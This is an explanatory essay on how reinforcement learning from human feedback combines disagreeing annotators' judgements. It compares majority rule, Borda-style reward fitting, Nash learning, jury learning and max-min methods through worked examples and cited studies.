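# Counting annotators versus weighing their reasons in human feedback for AI

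## How human feedback trains a model and what happens when annotators disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or leave out dangerous advice. So developers pay or recruit people, called annotators, to compare the model's answers and say which is better. Further training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

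Annotators often disagree, but training needs one result, so developers use an aggregation rule to turn many people's judgements into one. The most familiar is majority rule, which adopts whatever more than half of the annotators chose. It is simple and inexpensive, but it ignores who the dissenters are and why they dissent. People who study the problem disagree about whether it should consider these things.

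### From a preference comparison to a model's behaviour

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that they have been drinking and asks whether they can take a painkiller. The model produces two replies, a friendly one (A) and a drier one (B). Nine annotators compare them and seven prefer A. Of the two who prefer B, one dislikes A's tone, and the other has noticed that A omits a risk to the liver.

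Each of those nine choices is a preference comparison, one annotator's pick of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers use such choices. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference comparisons.

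Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting the winner of a contest between two items. Each answer has a score r, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A over B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp(r), the number e raised to the power r, turns each score into a positive strength. A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

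Training finds scores that fit the recorded choices. For each preference comparison, the penalty, or loss, is −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The loss is about 0.1 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, and about 2.3 if it gave that answer a 10% chance. Software adjusts the reward model step by step to lower the average loss.

Suppose the model is trained on all nine painkiller votes, seven for A and two for B. If p is the predicted chance that A wins, the total loss is −7 log p − 2 log(1 − p). It is smallest at p = 7/9, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.25 between the two scores. This gap reflects the proportion of votes, but it would fit either nine people who each lean mildly towards A and would pick it 78% of the time, or two camps with firm and opposite views. The training data also contains nothing about the liver, since each vote records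 only "A" or "B".

The last step can widen the gap. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ideally, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, then β = 1 leaves A ahead by 3.5 to 1, the same as the vote. At β = 4 the ratio is about 150 to 1, so users would almost never see B, even though two of the nine annotators preferred it.

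Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same preference comparisons to train the language model directly, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. As Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, such methods also start from annotators' judgements, so developers must still choose an aggregation rule.

Human preference comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback used to train models. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes the growing use of AI models as judges, and separate training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Automatic checks cannot settle questions of tone, such as whether a reply about painkillers is too casual. Nobody outside the leading developers knows their exact mix of human and AI judgements, though Lambert reports that they still treat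 human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Where disagreement disappears

If only one person labels a comparison, the dataset can't record any disagreement about it. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by just one contractor each, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* attributes to cost. If developers had picked one of the nine painkiller annotators at random, there would have been a seven in nine chance that the dataset recorded a win for A, and an eight in nine chance that the person who noticed the liver risk never saw the item.

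When several people judge an item, developers commonly reduce their votes to one majority label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, call this standard practice for reward models. A 5–4 split, a 7–2 split and a unanimous vote then produce the same label. The majority label also drops the minority votes that held the score gap at 1.25. With only a win for A on record, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes extreme, because developers usually pass over the data only once.

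Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping every annotator's vote helps a reward model capture disagreement, as the arithmetic for a single item suggests it should. They trained reward models both on majority labels and on all the individual labels pooled together, then compared the results on 500 held-out examples from each of two datasets. On one dataset, pooling made the Bradley–Terry reward model less confident across the board. Its average prediction for the chosen answer fell from 79% to 67% on items where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on items that most of them had called a tie. But pooling did not separate the contested items from the agreed ones. The reward models still favoured one answer on split items about as firmly as on items with high agreement. A reward model has to generalise to new prompts, and a single score per answer cannot represent the fact that people divide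 on a certain kind of question. The researchers got better results from a reward model that predicts a spread of scores.

Developers also remove dissenting judgements, and sometimes the annotators who make them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA built a public dataset of ratings with a data vendor. The team collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three closest together. The vendor dropped annotators who consistently had low agreement with the others. The team then discarded the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining ratings still differed widely. In total, the filtering excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a statistic where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

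A decent argument for this filtering is that some annotators click carelessly or misread the instructions, and a reward model that learns from their choices learns noise. The filtered dataset held only about 10,000 pairs of answers, yet a reward model trained on it had the top score on RewardBench, a standard test, in June 2024. But each item in that test has one answer marked as right, so a high score cannot show whether the filtering also removed sound minority views. Filtering also doesn't always help. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), leaving out workers with lower agreement rates brought no improvement.

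A filter can make a split among annotators look like consensus. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to score each pair from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). They kept the three scores nearest to each other and excluded the item only if those three still differed by more than 2. If five of the painkiller annotators had scored their pair this way, three might have given −2 in favour of A and the two dissenters 2 in favour of B. The procedure would drop the two dissenting scores before checking for disagreement, so it would record a clear preference for A. Milder splits can also be lost. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which used the same filtering method, reports an overall preference of zero for 22% of samples, from votes such as two slight preferences one way and one the other.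 The team left all of those samples out of training.

Selecting annotators can have this effect before any judging begins. Coyne notes that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants for the InstructGPT work who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Some disagreements also don't show because the answers on offer are too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they wanted a chatbot's answers to reflect. They then sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models. In 60% to 80% of cases, the set contained no answer with a traditional outlook, or none that put economic and physical security first. An annotator who would have preferred such an answer can only choose among the others, so the disagreement goes unrecorded.

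### How often annotators disagree

In the *Diverging Preferences* study, Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes behind two datasets. They counted annotators as divided on a pair of answers when they disagreed on which was better, and set aside pairs on which everybody was close to indifferent. By that measure, annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

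Other projects report how often two annotators pick the same answer, where coin-flipping would give 50%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. In the summarisation project the figure was 72%, and the researchers themselves agreed no more than about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on only 56% of pairings, though persuasiveness is unusually subjective. Nine annotators who split 7–2 form 36 possible pairs, of which 22, or 61%, agree. An 8–1 split gives 78%. A dataset with 73% agreement therefore has, on average, a level of dissent between those two splits, so the painkiller example is plausible.

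*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates error, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from label variation, which is disagreement with valid grounds on more than one side. Citing the *Diverging Preferences* results, it attributes under a quarter of disagreements to pure error and most of the rest to things like taste and unclear prompts. The painkiller case shows why the two are hard to tell apart from votes alone. The disagreement over tone is label variation, but the one over liver risk involves error. The seven annotators were wrong about that risk, so a filter that removes outliers would drop the one annotator who was right.

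### Votes, rationales and reasons

In a second invented case with the same numbers, nine annotators judge a reply that tells a joke about a religious group. Seven approve of the reply, and the two who object belong to the group.

A majority label treats this exactly like the painkiller case, and so does a reward model, but the objections differ in kind. Anyone can look up whether the painkiller endangers the liver of a person who has been drinking, and if it does, the omission is equally serious whether one annotator objects or eight do. Whether the joke is acceptable can't be settled that way. If the objection to it deserves extra weight, that is partly because the joke is about the two people objecting, and they may know something about its effect that the other seven do not. The complaint about A's tone also comes from two people, as the liver objection does, but it is a matter of taste,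 and the other seven have the opposite taste.

To describe these differences, we need to distinguish votes, rationales and reasons. A vote is the choice of A or B. A rationale is the explanation an annotator writes for that choice. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an answer, whoever states it and however many people share it. An objection is a reason against the answer most annotators prefer. The annotator who spotted the liver risk might write only that B is "more thorough", so that her vote and rationale are recorded but her reason is not. Another annotator might write a fluent rationale that gives no good reason, such as that A ignores the liver when A mentions it. And if the annotator who disliked A's tone switches to A, the vote moves to 8–1 but the medical case against A is just as strong.

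Some datasets now record annotators' reasons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to explain every choice in 10 to 50 words, but they calculated the overall preference from the scores alone. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues assembled at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons. Written explanations accompany 44% of its annotations, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 items.

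There are three main positions on what to do when annotators split 7–2. The first is that every vote should count equally and the majority label should be used. The second is that some people's votes should count for more, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggested for text that disproportionately affects a minority group. The third is that a disputed label should depend on whether the objection is sound, even if only one annotator raises it.

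If every annotator counts equally, reply A wins and the joke is approved. Reweighting annotators could easily reverse the verdict on the joke, but it would reverse the painkiller label only if developers had known in advance to give more weight to the annotator who raised the liver warning, perhaps because she was a pharmacist. Deciding by reasons reverses the painkiller label as soon as someone checks the medical facts, but it leaves open what would make an objection to a joke valid.

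## The case for counting every annotator equally

With only two answers to choose between, a developer who wants to treat annotators as equals has almost no alternative to majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved this in 1952. In his theorem each person votes for A, votes for B or abstains, and the aggregation rule has to meet four conditions:

- It gives a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible set of votes.
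- It is anonymous: if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- It is neutral: if everybody's vote flips, the result flips too.
- It is responsive: if A is level or ahead and one person moves towards A, A wins.

Only majority rule meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the totals can matter. Neutrality then makes equal totals a tie. Responsiveness means that one extra vote breaks the tie and that further votes for the same side can't undo the win.

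Anyone who wants a different rule for two answers has to give up one of these conditions. Giving some groups heavier votes violates anonymity, and letting a single safety complaint block an answer violates neutrality, since blocking then takes fewer votes than approving. There may be good reasons for either choice, but the developer owes the other annotators an explanation. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add the practical point that a principled way of combining input from a broad group is likely to make the system fairer and more widely accepted.

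### When the majority is likely to be right

May's theorem is about fairness, and a fair vote can still pick the worse answer about the painkiller. The argument that majorities also tend to be accurate goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each annotator independently has the same chance p of picking it. If p is above 50%, a majority of an odd number of annotators is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below 50%, the majority is less accurate than a single annotator, and its accuracy falls as the group grows.

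For nine annotators, the majority is right if at least five are. The chance that exactly k are right is

C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. With p = 65%, the chances for five, six, seven, eight and nine correct annotators are about 21.9%, 27.2%, 21.6%, 10.0% and 2.1%. They add up to 83%. Three such annotators would manage 72%, and 101 of them about 99.9%.

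Under the same assumptions, a 7–2 vote for A is strong evidence that A is better. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. The two votes for B cancel two of the votes for A, which leaves five, and 1.86 to the fifth power is about 22. Someone who began with no opinion should now put the odds that A is better at about 22 to 1. This is a serious argument against giving way to dissenters. If we know only that two people out of nine disagreed, the most likely explanation is that those two made a mistake.

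Now suppose the annotators share a blind spot, such as not knowing that the painkiller is riskier after drinking, and each has only a 40% chance of picking the better answer. The majority of nine is then right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. A 7–2 vote for A now means the odds are more than 7 to 1 against A. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which of the two cases applies.

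Independence matters because annotators who make the same mistakes add little to each other. If eight annotators copied the ninth, the majority would be right exactly as often as the ninth, 65% of the time. More realistically, annotators might be right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 25% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something misleads most people. Each annotator is still right 65% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is now right only 77% of the time, instead of the 83% it would reach if their errors were independent. Adding more annotators could never push it above 80%, because the majority of a large group will get nearly all of the misleading items wrong.

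Screening annotators for agreement, as OpenAI and NVIDIA's vendor did, probably makes this worse. Even when it raises average accuracy, it selects for people who think alike, and their errors are less likely to cancel out.

### Cost, and who would decide otherwise

Counting votes is cheaper than weighing reasons because a program can tally annotators' clicks, while somebody would have to read every disputed item to examine the reasons for each side. At the rates of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would produce between 24,000 and 39,000 disputes. Collecting nine votes on an item costs nine times as much as collecting one, but a single vote gives no protection against one person's mistake on that item. The reward model recovers some of that protection by learning from many similar items.

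Counting also means that nobody has to decide whose argument is good. An adjudicator who works for the developer might, even in good faith, find the objections she already agrees with more convincing. Outsiders would have trouble checking her work, whereas anyone who has the votes can recount them. This advantage is limited because the developer still picks the annotators, writes their instructions and chooses which judgements to filter out. A developer who wants a particular result can do a lot to get it through those choices.

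### What standard training computes

The arguments so far are about majority rule, which standard training follows only in simple cases. With a single pair of answers, the one with more votes always gets the higher score, because the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of votes (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026, *Differential Voting*). With a third answer, training can depart from majority rule.

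Suppose five annotators rank three answers to a prompt. Three rank them A > B > C, and the other two rank them B > C > A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example with colours instead of answers. The table below shows how many annotators prefer the answer on the left to the one at the top.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda count |
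|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the answer that wins every head-to-head majority vote. But standard training would favour B, which has the highest Borda count, the total of an answer's wins across all annotators and opponents.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that this holds in general when annotators have different preferences. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to work on tournament rankings and give a short proof. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^−x), the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a score gap of x. If every pair is equally common in the data, the total loss is proportional to

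−Σ P(y, z) log σ(r_y − r_z)

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r_y to zero gives

Σ σ(r_y − r_z) = Σ P(y, z)

where both sums run over y's opponents. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for y. So training matches each answer's predicted total of wins to its actual total, and doesn't have to get any particular contest right. To see that the order must match too, add ½ to both sides for y's comparison with itself. The left-hand side is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

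Solving these equations for the five annotators gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A.

The derivation assumes that the reward model can give every answer its own score, that there is enough data to estimate each share accurately, and that all pairs come up equally often. It also needs a best fit with finite scores, which doesn't exist if, for example, one answer beats every other unanimously. Real training departs from all of these assumptions to some extent, and the sampling assumption matters a lot. B leads only because of its wins over C. If the developer had never generated C, A would have won 3–2. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding near-duplicates of an answer, which language models often produce, can change the scores of the other answers.

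It isn't obvious that A should win, since two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks B last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. Both rules treat annotators equally, so equal standing is no reason to prefer one over the other. When there are more than two answers, many rules count everyone equally, and they can produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

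A developer can get closer to majority rule by replacing the votes on each pair with a majority label before fitting the reward model. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this implements the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none. So the common practice of using majority labels at least ranks the Condorcet winner first.

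*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites another of Xiao and colleagues' results, that RLHF also respects majorities if a single annotator labels each comparison. But the majority is then only that annotator's preference. A randomly chosen member of the five would put B above A 40% of the time.

### Whether training respects majorities and unanimous choices

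Researchers have tested training methods against two requirements from voting theory. Unanimity requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Majority consistency requires that if the head-to-head majorities form a consistent ranking, the scores follow that ranking. Borda count satisfies unanimity but fails majority consistency, as the example with five annotators shows.

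An actual reward model can fail both. It calculates each answer's score from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that a linear model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide range of similar losses, can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

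Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with only one voter. For example, an annotator might care a lot about accuracy and a little about detail, while the reward model has a fixed total weight to divide between the two. Answer 1 is much more detailed than answer 2 and equally accurate. Answer 3 is very slightly more accurate than answer 2 and very slightly less detailed, so the annotator prefers it to answer 2. Large differences affect the loss most, so training puts nearly all of the weight on detail and ranks answer 2 above answer 3, contradicting the only annotator it learned from. With several annotators, no explicit limit on the total weight is needed, because their disagreements penalise large scores in either direction, which has much the same effect.

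Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They also show that unanimity holds for linear models on an idealised dataset, where the differences between compared options are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions, but majority consistency can still fail.

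These theorems show that failures are possible but give little indication of how common they are. The models they cover are simpler than real reward models, which usually learn their features along with the weights. Large groups of annotators are also seldom unanimous, though Hollender and Kraiczy mainly have in mind a handful of written principles acting as the voters. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, provide some evidence from real preferences. They designed a training method that penalises a linear model for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On a dataset called Machine Deliberation, the resulting model had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model. Many violations therefore remained, and some are unavoidable because a linear model can't produce most of the possible rankings when answers greatly outnumber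 features.

Majority preferences sometimes form a cycle, even when each annotator's ranking is coherent. Two-thirds of annotators might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Dong and colleagues show why no set of scores can fit all three majorities. Fitting each one requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to total about 2.08. But they must add up to zero, because the cycle ends where it started.

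### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by doing without scores. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then sets up a game in which two language models each try to write the preferred answer. Training aims for an equilibrium, in which no rival strategy would win more than half the time. As in standard RLHF, a penalty limits how far the language model drifts.

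Without that penalty, the equilibrium is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives that answer, so it would answer A for the five annotators. If the majorities form a cycle, the model randomizes among the answers. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. At equilibrium, the model answers A 3/11 of the time, B 7/11 and C 1/11, and all three answers do equally well against this mixture.

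There is a mathematical case that Nash learning makes better use of votes than standard RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the average satisfaction a method delivers with the best achievable, in the worst case consistent with the votes. They prove that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, and that standard RLHF has a weaker one, or none if the pairs are not independent random draws.

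Nash learning is still winner-takes-all when there are two answers. On the 7–2 painkiller vote, Nash learning without the penalty would give reply A every time, and the minority would have no influence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule intended to give groups influence in proportion to their size. However, the rule violates majority consistency except in the limit where one of its settings goes to infinity.

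Nash learning can also make an answer less likely when someone ranks it higher. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, tested it on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four answers to each of 1,399 prompts. In one case, when a single person moved an answer up their ranking, its probability fell from 59% to 45%. The researchers prove that this can't happen if the penalty for drifting is strong enough, but the threshold is at least 15 times the setting that Munos and colleagues used in their reported experiments.

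DPO never has that fault, but adding a new annotator who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely. In the most striking CoVal example, the probability fell from 87% to 27%. Holliday and colleagues looked at the minority of prompts in the dataset where one annotator could shift an answer's probability by at least a percentage point. At DPO's usual setting, about 14% to 20% of these prompts contained a case where adding someone who ranked an answer first lowered its probability, or adding someone who ranked it last raised it.

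The order of training also matters for Nash learning, though not for DPO. For 18% to 21% of prompts, Holliday and colleagues could split the annotators into two groups such that Nash learning gave different results depending on which group's votes it used first. The differences were often large. On one prompt, the model gave one answer practically every time when trained on the first group and then the second, and a different answer when the order was reversed. Developers often train in stages, so this is a problem for anyone who chose Nash learning to give annotators equal influence.

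### The liver warning and the complaint about tone

Better voting rules could fix many of these faults, but the objection that matters most in the painkiller case would remain. One dissenter objected to the tone and the other to the missing liver warning, but both voted B. If both had objected to the tone, or both to the missing warning, the nine ballots would have been the same. Any rule that uses only the ballots must therefore give the same result in all three situations. This includes majority rule, Borda count, the Copeland rule, Nash learning, and rules that give some annotators more weight than others.

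Votes also don't record how much is at stake. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can have the same vote shares but differ in which answer would satisfy them more on average. An over-friendly reply does a user very little harm, while a user who gets no warning about their liver could end up in hospital.

Diversity doesn't solve this on its own. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that input from different kinds of people makes it less likely that something important gets missed. That is plausible, and it worked in the painkiller case, where one annotator noticed the risk. But under majority rule, her insight affects the result only if at least four others vote the same way.

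Defenders of counting reply that the painkiller example is unrepresentative, because the reader already knows that the dissenter is right and a developer doesn't. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, the odds are 22 to 1 that the seven are right, and a policy of deferring to confident minorities would let through many confident mistakes. Defenders also argue that the problem is how the vote was set up. The developer could show all nine annotators the warning and ask them to vote again, or take separate votes on safety and tone, and still count everyone equally. Defenders can also point out that someone has to decide whether an objection is sound. If a panel decides, its members will sometimes disagree and presumably have to vote.

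The first reply is right about the average case, but it assumes that annotators' errors are independent, and people who don't know a medical fact tend to make the same error. Changing the ballot seems more promising, though anyone who proposes it accepts that a bare choice between A and B leaves out something the developer needs. The question about who decides is harder to answer for some disputes than for others. A pharmacist could settle the point about the liver without a vote, but anyone who overrules the seven annotators who approved of the joke about a religious group will have to explain why their own judgement should count for more.

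## The case for changing whose votes count

One reply to the seven annotators who approved of the joke is that the joke wasn't about them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement demeans that group. They bear the consequences if it does, and they probably know more from experience about the harm such statements cause.

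The point about consequences would hold even if the two objectors were no better informed than anybody else and explained themselves badly, just as a patient can refuse an operation without arguing well. The point about experience concerns accuracy, and the reasoning behind the jury theorem shows how much it could matter. Suppose members of the group judge such jokes correctly 80% of the time and everyone else 55% of the time, with independent errors. The seven approvals multiply the odds that the joke is harmless by about 4 ((0.55/0.45)^7 ≈ 4.1), while the two objections multiply the odds that it is demeaning by 16 ((0.8/0.2)^2). On these numbers, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the objectors are right.

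Supporters can add that majority rule already favours some groups, because only the people the developer happened to recruit get a vote. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that majority labels match the views of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are scarce in typical pools. If the developer had recruited all nine annotators from the religious group, the joke might have lost 9–0. Giving some people's votes more weight violates May's anonymity condition, but on this view equal votes are not obviously fairer when the choice of voters was accidental.

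### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turned this view into an algorithm. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) and other earlier work had already trained models to predict individual annotators' labels. Jury learning added an explicit choice about whose predicted labels decide. The researchers applied it to classifiers that detect toxic comments, in five steps:

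1. Train a model of every annotator. The dataset held 107,620 social media comments, with ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people each, out of a pool of 17,280. The model learns from the comment's text, the groups each annotator belongs to and the annotator's own past ratings. It can then predict how any of them would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy.
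2. Allocate seats. A developer fills a jury of twelve by describing each juror, for example as a Black woman or a conservative.
3. Draw 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description.
4. Predict every juror's rating, and average the ratings within each jury.
5. Report the median of the 100 averages, which the researchers call the median-of-means.

The median keeps one odd jury from changing the result much. If five juries had averages of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the median would be 1.1, while the mean would be 1.38.

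The system can also find the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. Say the model predicts that members of the religious group would rate the joke 2.0 and other people 0.6, and that a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is at least 1. A jury with two members of the group averages 0.83 and lets the joke through, but a jury with four averages 1.07 and finds it toxic. Developers can also assign seats by topic, so that a comment about a group automatically puts more of its members on the jury.

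The software predicts each juror's rating separately, and Gordon and colleagues explicitly leave out the deliberation of real trial juries.

Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings fairly well, with an average error of 0.61, against 0.90 for a conventional classifier that gives one answer for everybody. Among the racial groups reported, the conventional classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning. When the researchers treated the ten people who had rated a comment as its jury, the error in the predicted verdict was 0.27, against 0.41 for the conventional classifier on combined labels.

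Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the results. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Their verdicts differed from the conventional classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be the divisive ones. Some of these differences may have come from better prediction rather than the juries' makeup, because the conventional classifier was a different kind of model. The 13.6% figure also does not measure whether the juries' verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues think there is often no single right answer, so Coyne reads the method as giving jurors authority to decide.

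### Later work on predicting individual annotators

A developer who uses jury learning has to know which group a comment concerns. Fleisig and colleagues automated that step in 2023. One model predicted which groups a text might harm, and another predicted how annotators from those groups would rate it, using their demographics and their answers to a short survey. This cut the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. The first model was less reliable than the second. On 100 hand-labelled texts, it listed exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to flag texts for human review, and warn against relying on them instead of recruiting more members of minorities.

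*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the jury to language models. The language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each personal reward model is a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, so adding a juror only requires estimating its weights. Freedman tested this on simulated jurors with values she had assigned to the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers. The choice of voting rule still matters once the jurors are chosen, because on a jury that mixed the centuries, instant-runoff voting usually picked one answer to a question about gender equality and Borda count another.

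Predicting each annotator's label separately may not help a minority if the predictions are then simply averaged. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 test posts. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), they were divided only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on the share of votes each label received, and one that made separate predictions for 106 annotators and averaged them.

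| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Individual annotators, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Predictions matching a minority label | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The third classifier's lower accuracy on disputed posts can't be explained by its having learned the minority's view, because it sided with the minority barely more often than the others did. It was only less confident when it was wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the individual predictions recombines the votes, which can obscure what the model has learned about dissenters. They could not test jury learning, because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators.

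With three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could also mean that one person misread it. The researchers looked for signs of this in the words annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. This overlap is evidence against careless reading, but it can't show whether the differences came from people's backgrounds or their temperaments.

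### Three ways to treat a 20% minority

Other methods give minorities influence by formula, without a developer filling seats. Suppose 80% of people want answer A and 20% want answer B, and everyone gets a satisfaction of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the methods give these results:

| Training method | Chance of answer A | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average |
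|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Personalised | depends on the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Max-min training serves whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the aim as

max over π of min over u of F_u(π)

where π is the model's behaviour and F_u(π) is the average reward that group u gets from it. If the model answers A with probability p, the two groups get p and 1 − p, and the smaller of these is largest when p is a half. The minority's size makes no difference, so a group of 1% would also get its way half the time. If there were a compromise answer worth 0.7 to both groups, max-min training would choose it every time, although A has the higher average. *MPO* (2025) relates the method to training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards: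 max-min is the case where the weights are the least favourable ones for the model.

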